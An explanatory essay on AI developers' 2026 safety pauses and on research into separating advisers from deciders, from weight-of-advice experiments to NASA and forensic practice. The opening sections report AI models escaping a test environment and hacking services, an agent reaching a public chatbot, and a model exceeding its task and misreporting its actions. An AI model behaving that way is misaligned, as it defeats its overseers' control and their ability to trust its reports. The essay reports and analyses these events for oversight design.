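| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | No new release date |

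Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Separately, on 6 August OpenAI concluded from a few days of results that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its Astra model, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It delayed Astra's release without waiting for proof of those abilities, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it also told the White House about the delay.

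The August pause covered reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer to gather more evidence from smaller runs, according to the statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's later *Path to Astra*. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, its president and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly defended the pause. Under the framework the decision was Altman's or his delegate's, but the statements present it as the company's.

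In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). One trigger was an incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the pause as covering its higher-risk training environments. The two statements are compatible, because a company can pause work even when its rules don't require it. But the pause had probably already begun when Anthropic said that none was required, which readers of that first statement would not have guessed.

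OpenAI's second stop came after an agent that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot on 20 September. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Someone may have spent that time checking whether the alert was genuine, but it would have been safer to stop the run first, because developers can usually resume a halted training run from a saved copy.

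OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one in that incident, in October, but confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model sometimes went beyond its task without asking and did not always accurately report what it had done. Explaining the decision to the Wall Street Journal, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the developers had made the model less "lazy", so that it kept going when a task became hard, but this persistence made it harder to keep the model within its authority.

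Jain said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the report did not say which ones. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether an earlier model would have passed the same test. Because OpenAI cancelled the launch, no one will learn how the model would have behaved with the public.

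No recommendation from an advisory body, or dissent from one of its members, seems to have become public in any of the five cases.

### Outside advisers, publication and veto

Companies already have several ways to consult outsiders. OpenAI's framework lets its Safety Advisory Group ask independent experts for a non-binding opinion, and in December 2025 the company announced an advisory "Frontier Risk Council" of security specialists (Coulton 2025, *OpenAI*).

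Two proposals from September 2026 would give outsiders a larger role in checking AI developers. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside a company. He committed Anthropic to having them, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

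Evaluators inside a company could see a worrying result before a release, while an auditor who arrives later may see only a tidy report. But seeing a problem early is of limited use to the public if the evaluators can tell only the company's leaders, who are free to ignore them and have a strong reason to go ahead. In Robodebt, a government department ignored hundreds of unpublished rulings against its calculation for years.

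The events of August and September are weaker evidence against this objection than they seem. OpenAI stopped work and shelved a model without any adviser having a veto, but a company has much more reason to announce that it followed a safety warning than that it overruled one. If OpenAI's leaders had rejected the advisory group's recommendation on another model, the public record could look the same.

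A veto would solve this, but advisers who can block a release become decision-makers. They may block too many releases, because people will blame them for a disaster but rarely for a useful product that never appeared. Formal power may also go unused. A commenter in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an older discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice.

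Publication is a smaller commitment for a company. OpenAI could commit to stating, for each major release, whether its leaders followed the advisory group's recommendation and, if not, why. It could redact technical details that would help an attacker and still disclose that there was a disagreement. It could also let the group delay a release once, for a fixed period, to run a specified test. That deadline would guard against advisers stalling indefinitely, as the ban on filibusters does.

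## Experiments on separating advisers from deciders

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the chief executive, who decides. Psychologists have studied this division of labour since the 1990s, usually with lower-stakes questions, such as how many calories an orange contains.

### How much weight advice gets

In the standard judge-adviser experiment, one person, the judge, estimates a quantity. The judge then sees an estimate from an adviser, who may be a person, a group or an algorithm, and gives a final answer. Researchers measure the adviser's influence by how much of the gap between the two estimates the judge closes:

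weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge guesses that two cities are 200 km apart, an adviser says 300 km, and the judge settles on 230 km. The judge has moved 30 km of the 100 km toward the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.3. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it.

If the true distance is 260 km, the judge's first guess was wrong by 60 km and the adviser's by 40 km, but their average, 250 km, is wrong by only 10 km. Averaging helps this much because the truth lies between the two guesses. If the true distance is 320 km, both guesses are too low and the average is wrong by 70 km, which is worse than the adviser's guess but better than the judge's. When two people are about equally well informed and make independent errors, a weight of 0.5 is usually best.

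*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) pooled 129 sets of data from 17,296 people. On average, judges moved 39% of the way towards the advice, less than the 50% that would weight both estimates equally. They moved 32% of the way towards advisers who seemed poor and 48% towards those who seemed good. Few people consistently move by the average amount. Many keep their own estimate, adopt the adviser's or split the difference. People also give too little extra weight to advice from groups. If the advice is the average of four independent people's estimates, a judge would have to move 80% of the way towards it to weight all five estimates equally.

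People do not always discount advice, however. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, studied 49 contestants on a Norwegian game show with prizes of up to about $10,000. The contestants gave advice an average weight of 0.58. The high stakes may not explain this weight, because contestants also chose when to ask for advice, faced some of their advisers in public and answered unusually hard questions, such as how far a cow walks in a day. Their estimates did not improve much after they received advice. In another experiment, general practitioners judging fictional patients' risk of cancer gave an algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.54.

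### Deciding without a first opinion

People who already have an opinion can find it harder to use other people's opinions. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. About half were told the name of each food, gave their own estimate and then saw five estimates drawn at random from earlier participants. The others saw six such estimates, but with a letter such as "D" in place of the food's name.

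The students who knew the food were less accurate and more confident. Their final answers were wrong by 76 calories on average, compared with 66 for the students who did not know it. Averaging the six estimates would have given an error of 55. The students who knew the food kept their own first estimate in more than half of cases, and they gained about as much accuracy from six opinions as they would have from averaging two at random.

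In a second experiment, the students who knew the food still did worse by about the same margin, even though nobody had to give a first estimate. In a third experiment, students combined five estimates without knowing the food, then learned what it was and could revise their answer. Their revised answers were off by 66 calories, compared with 78 for students who had known the food from the start.

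These results seem to count against making people judge first, as cognitive forcing does. But, as with the heart sounds, a first judgement can be useful to someone else even if the person who made it uses it badly. An institution can therefore have advisers record their views separately and have someone who has not yet taken a position combine them. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel mention a panel of physicians who wrote guidelines on gallbladder surgery in roughly this way, with an administrator who could not express an opinion and only averaged the members' views.

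The students in these experiments knew about as much as their advisers. A surgeon who knows far more than her advisers should give her own view more weight. Few real deciders can work without knowing what they are deciding, so judging from another person's perspective may be more practical. In separate studies, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people weighted opinions more equally, and were more accurate, when they did this.

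### Facts that only one person knows

A decider also cannot weigh a fact that nobody mentions. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, with the eight good points divided among the four members. The researchers had told them that other members might have information they lacked.

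| What members had read | Members who preferred A beforehand | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% of 18 |
| Part, favouring B | 25% | 24% of 21 |
| Part, with two members' notes favouring B and two members' favouring C | 21% | 12% of 17 |

Discussion did not make up for the members' partial information. Where the notes favoured B, support for B rose from 61% of members before discussion to 75% after. Only seven of the 38 groups with partial information chose A, and each of those had started with at least two members who preferred A.

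Part of the explanation is probability. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, and a fact known to only one has a 30% chance. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much of the unshared information its members discussed.

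Mentioning a fact does not always lead people to consider it. On the Vincennes, nobody took up the officer's suggestion that the aircraft might be an airliner. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt showed in 2003 that people who have already chosen an option find it harder to use information that favours another.

Leaders can narrow a team's discussion by speaking first. In *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis* (1977), Flowers had some leaders state their preferred solution early and others hold back and encourage discussion. Teams whose leader held back proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. The person who makes the decision should therefore usually speak last.

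### Assigned and genuine dissent

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to attack the favoured plan. Schwenk's *Effects of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on decision making* (1990) pooled laboratory experiments and found that devil's advocacy produced better decisions than an unchallenged expert recommendation. Dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions, had no clear advantage over devil's advocacy.

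Later experiments used groups whose members held different facts. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that an advocacy procedure led groups to discuss more information than unstructured discussion did.

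An appointed critic seems to help a group less than someone who really disagrees. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a genuine dissenter with three versions of the devil's advocate. Groups with the genuine dissenter came up with more and better solutions. One plausible reason is that a group can wait for an appointed critic to finish speaking, without having to change the critic's mind.

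In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed at the start, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to keep groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preference.

Disagreement did not help the groups in Stasser and Titus's experiment, where some members leaned towards B and others towards C. But Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) found in a larger experiment, with 135 groups, that groups whose members disagreed solved such problems more often, even when nobody had started with the right answer, and most often when someone had. An institution would therefore do better to look for an adviser who already doubts the plan than to assign a supporter to argue against it.

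Researchers have begun using language models as devil's advocates. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues gave groups an AI's recommendation and asked them to predict whether defendants would reoffend. A language model argued against either the recommendation or the group's majority view. When it argued against the recommendation, there was some evidence that groups became better at judging when to rely on the AI.

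In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied 12 groups, each with one junior and three senior members. Participants were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome when a language model supplied counterarguments, and junior members benefited most. Satisfaction doesn't measure accuracy, though, since a group may enjoy a discussion that leads to a bad decision.

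Unlike a junior employee, a language model has no career to risk by annoying a senior colleague. But it is still an appointed critic, and neither trial lasted long enough to show whether people start ignoring a model that objects at every meeting.

### Answering for a result or for a process

Telling people that they will have to justify themselves can also make them consider evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* with a simulated flight task like the one in their earlier work. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and obeyed fewer false instructions. Those held accountable for something else, such as speed, did not show the same improvement. An employer who checks only how fast reviewers clear their queue should therefore not expect them to catch more errors.

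In that task, anyone who looked at the gauges could find the right answer, so holding students accountable for accuracy gave them a reason to check. In many real decisions, luck also affects the result. An officer who skips an easy check and fires at an aircraft that turns out to be hostile gets a good result from a bad process. If the navy judges only results, it will praise him, and other officers may learn to skip the check. Judging the process means asking what he knew and whether he had time to find out more.

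Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people who had to account for how they reached their decisions were less likely to keep putting money into a failing product than people who had to account for the results. This may be because someone who will answer for a loss has a reason to hope that more money will reverse it.

Process accountability does not always work better than outcome accountability. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. Participants held accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, the group held accountable for reasoning was better at passing on useful knowledge.

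Forecasters make many predictions and soon learn which were right, but bail judges get no such feedback on the people they jail, so a court cannot fairly judge them on results alone. The tournament also suggests that advisers could be accountable mainly for explaining their evidence well, and deciders for both their reasons and, where measurable, their results.

### Hearings, spacecraft and fingerprints

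Some institutions require this separation. American agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission can investigate a company, charge it and hold the hearing. For formal hearings, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 therefore generally bars staff who investigate or prosecute a case from taking part in the decision or advising on it, except as witnesses or lawyers in public proceedings. These staff also cannot supervise the judge, and the judge may not discuss disputed facts with anyone in private. Agency heads are exempt, so commissioners who approved a charge can later rule on it.

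There is little evidence that this rule improves decisions. The Wall Street Journal calculated in *SEC Wins With In-House Judges* (2015) that the SEC had won against 90% of defendants in contested cases before its own judges and 69% in federal court. But the SEC chose where to bring each case, so the gap does not prove that its judges were biased. The rule is also easy to break by accident. In 2022 the SEC disclosed that support staff in its enforcement division had opened memos written for the commissioners who were deciding cases, and in 2023 it dismissed 42 pending cases.

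NASA separated technical judgement from schedules and budgets after losing the space shuttle Columbia. Foam hit the shuttle's wing during its launch in January 2003. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but managers did not obtain them, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. The board recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding, control over technical requirements and every exception to them, and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

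This authority does more than advise, because it can refuse an exception. But NASA's leaders can still overrule their engineers on whether to launch. In 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety recommended against launching Discovery until NASA had redesigned part of the fuel tank's foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. The two men recorded their objections but did not appeal, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight does not show that the risk was small. In February 2009 managers delayed another launch because engineers were not satisfied with the analysis of a faulty valve. In both cases the people deciding heard the engineers' reasons, unlike in 2003, when the engineers' concerns did not properly reach managers.

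Forensic laboratories can separate advising from deciding within one person's work. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. They told the examiners that the pair came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly identified a man. Four of the five changed their answer, although the prints were the same. Five examiners are too few to show how common this is.

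Under staged disclosure, an examiner marks and records the features of the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. A colleague holds back other details, such as a confession, unless the examiner needs them. The examiner can revise the first record but has to log each change.

*Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between analysis and comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2015) compared the features that 170 examiners marked before and after seeing the second print. Examiners had added or removed features in 90% of the cases where they declared a match. Most of these changes did no apparent harm, but in the only false match, the examiner had added almost all the matching features after seeing the second print. This could be seen only because the examiner's first markup had been recorded. The study is stronger evidence that staged disclosure exposes errors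 than that it prevents them, since laboratories seldom know the true answer in real cases.

### When letting a human decide makes things worse

Advice works only if the adviser can pass on what they know. A worker on a child-protection hotline may hear something in a caller's voice that she cannot easily put in a report. The county must then either act on the algorithm's prediction or let her decide. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, works out mathematically which option is better when the worker's priorities differ from the county's.

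In the model, the county and the worker each act once the probability of danger passes their own threshold, and they disagree when it falls between the two. Letting the worker decide is strictly better only if her private information could push the probability either below both thresholds or above both. Her information must be able to change the decision, and the county must agree with her choice either way.

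In an invented example, a county loses 7 units when it misses a danger and 3 when it investigates needlessly, so it wants to investigate whenever the probability of danger is above 30%. Investigations take up the worker's time, so she investigates only when the probability is above 50%. The algorithm estimates it at 60%. If the county acts on that estimate, it investigates, with an expected loss of 1.2 (0.4 × 3).

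| How often the worker's impression is right | Probability of danger after a reassuring impression | What she then does | County's expected loss if she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 60% | Investigates | 1.20 |
| 65% | 45% | Closes the case; the county would investigate | 1.89 |
| 80% | 27% | Closes the case; the county would too | 1.08 |

A somewhat informed worker does more harm here than an uninformed one, because she knows enough to change her mind but not enough to justify the change by the county's standards. Xu proves that whenever the thresholds differ and the human's information is imperfect, letting the human decide makes the expected result worse for at least one prediction.

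Xu applies this to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but reads the article as requiring a human to make every decision, which is stricter than the text. Xu also assumes that the county knows the worker's threshold and how good her information is, that she combines evidence correctly, and that the algorithm's probabilities are sound. Xu acknowledges that bias is hard to tell apart from private information in practice. The model also leaves out the benefit of a worker noticing that the scores themselves are faulty, as staff in Allegheny County apparently did.

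The result also suggests when an advisory role is enough. If the worker knows that the child has moved in with a grandmother, she can write that down and the county can check it. The county can then use her information without adopting her threshold. If she has only an impression, she may exaggerate it or play it down to get the decision she prefers, so the county cannot simply ask her for it.

### Time, responsibility and ignored advice

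Separating advisers from deciders takes time, but the NORAD conferences still recognised false alarms within minutes, and breast-screening panels rarely need to hurry. If a decision has to come within seconds, as at Überlingen, people can separate the roles when they write the rule beforehand. A leader who waits to speak until the advisers have finished adds almost no time to a meeting.

Separating advisers from deciders could also dilute responsibility. The advisers can say they had no power, and the decider can say the experts agreed. Giving each person something different to answer for helps. In 2006, NASA's engineers answered for their assessment of the foam, and Griffin answered for launching. When a committee jointly approves a launch, it is harder to tell who judged what.

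The more serious objection is that deciders can ignore advice, and the low average weight given to advice in the experiments suggests they often will. Requiring reasons did not solve this in Kentucky's bail courts. American administrative law handles this problem better, because an agency can reject its hearing judge's findings but they stay in the record. In *Universal Camera* (1951), the Supreme Court ruled that courts must take those findings into account when they review the agency's decision. This gives the agency a reason to answer the judge's arguments, since ignoring them makes its decision easier to overturn.

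Advisers can also gain too much power. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how court eunuchs in Tang dynasty China began as messengers, then gained control over which reports reached the emperor first. The emperor still decided, but on problems that others had chosen for him. Niu argues that AI systems that find, rank and summarise documents can put officials in the emperor's position. Niu's statistical evidence is weak, since countries with more digital administrations may have fewer publicly recorded AI failures simply because they have fewer failures. The mechanism is plausible, though, and an official could check for it with little effort by reading a few randomly chosen files in full before seeing the summaries, to find out what the summaries leave out.
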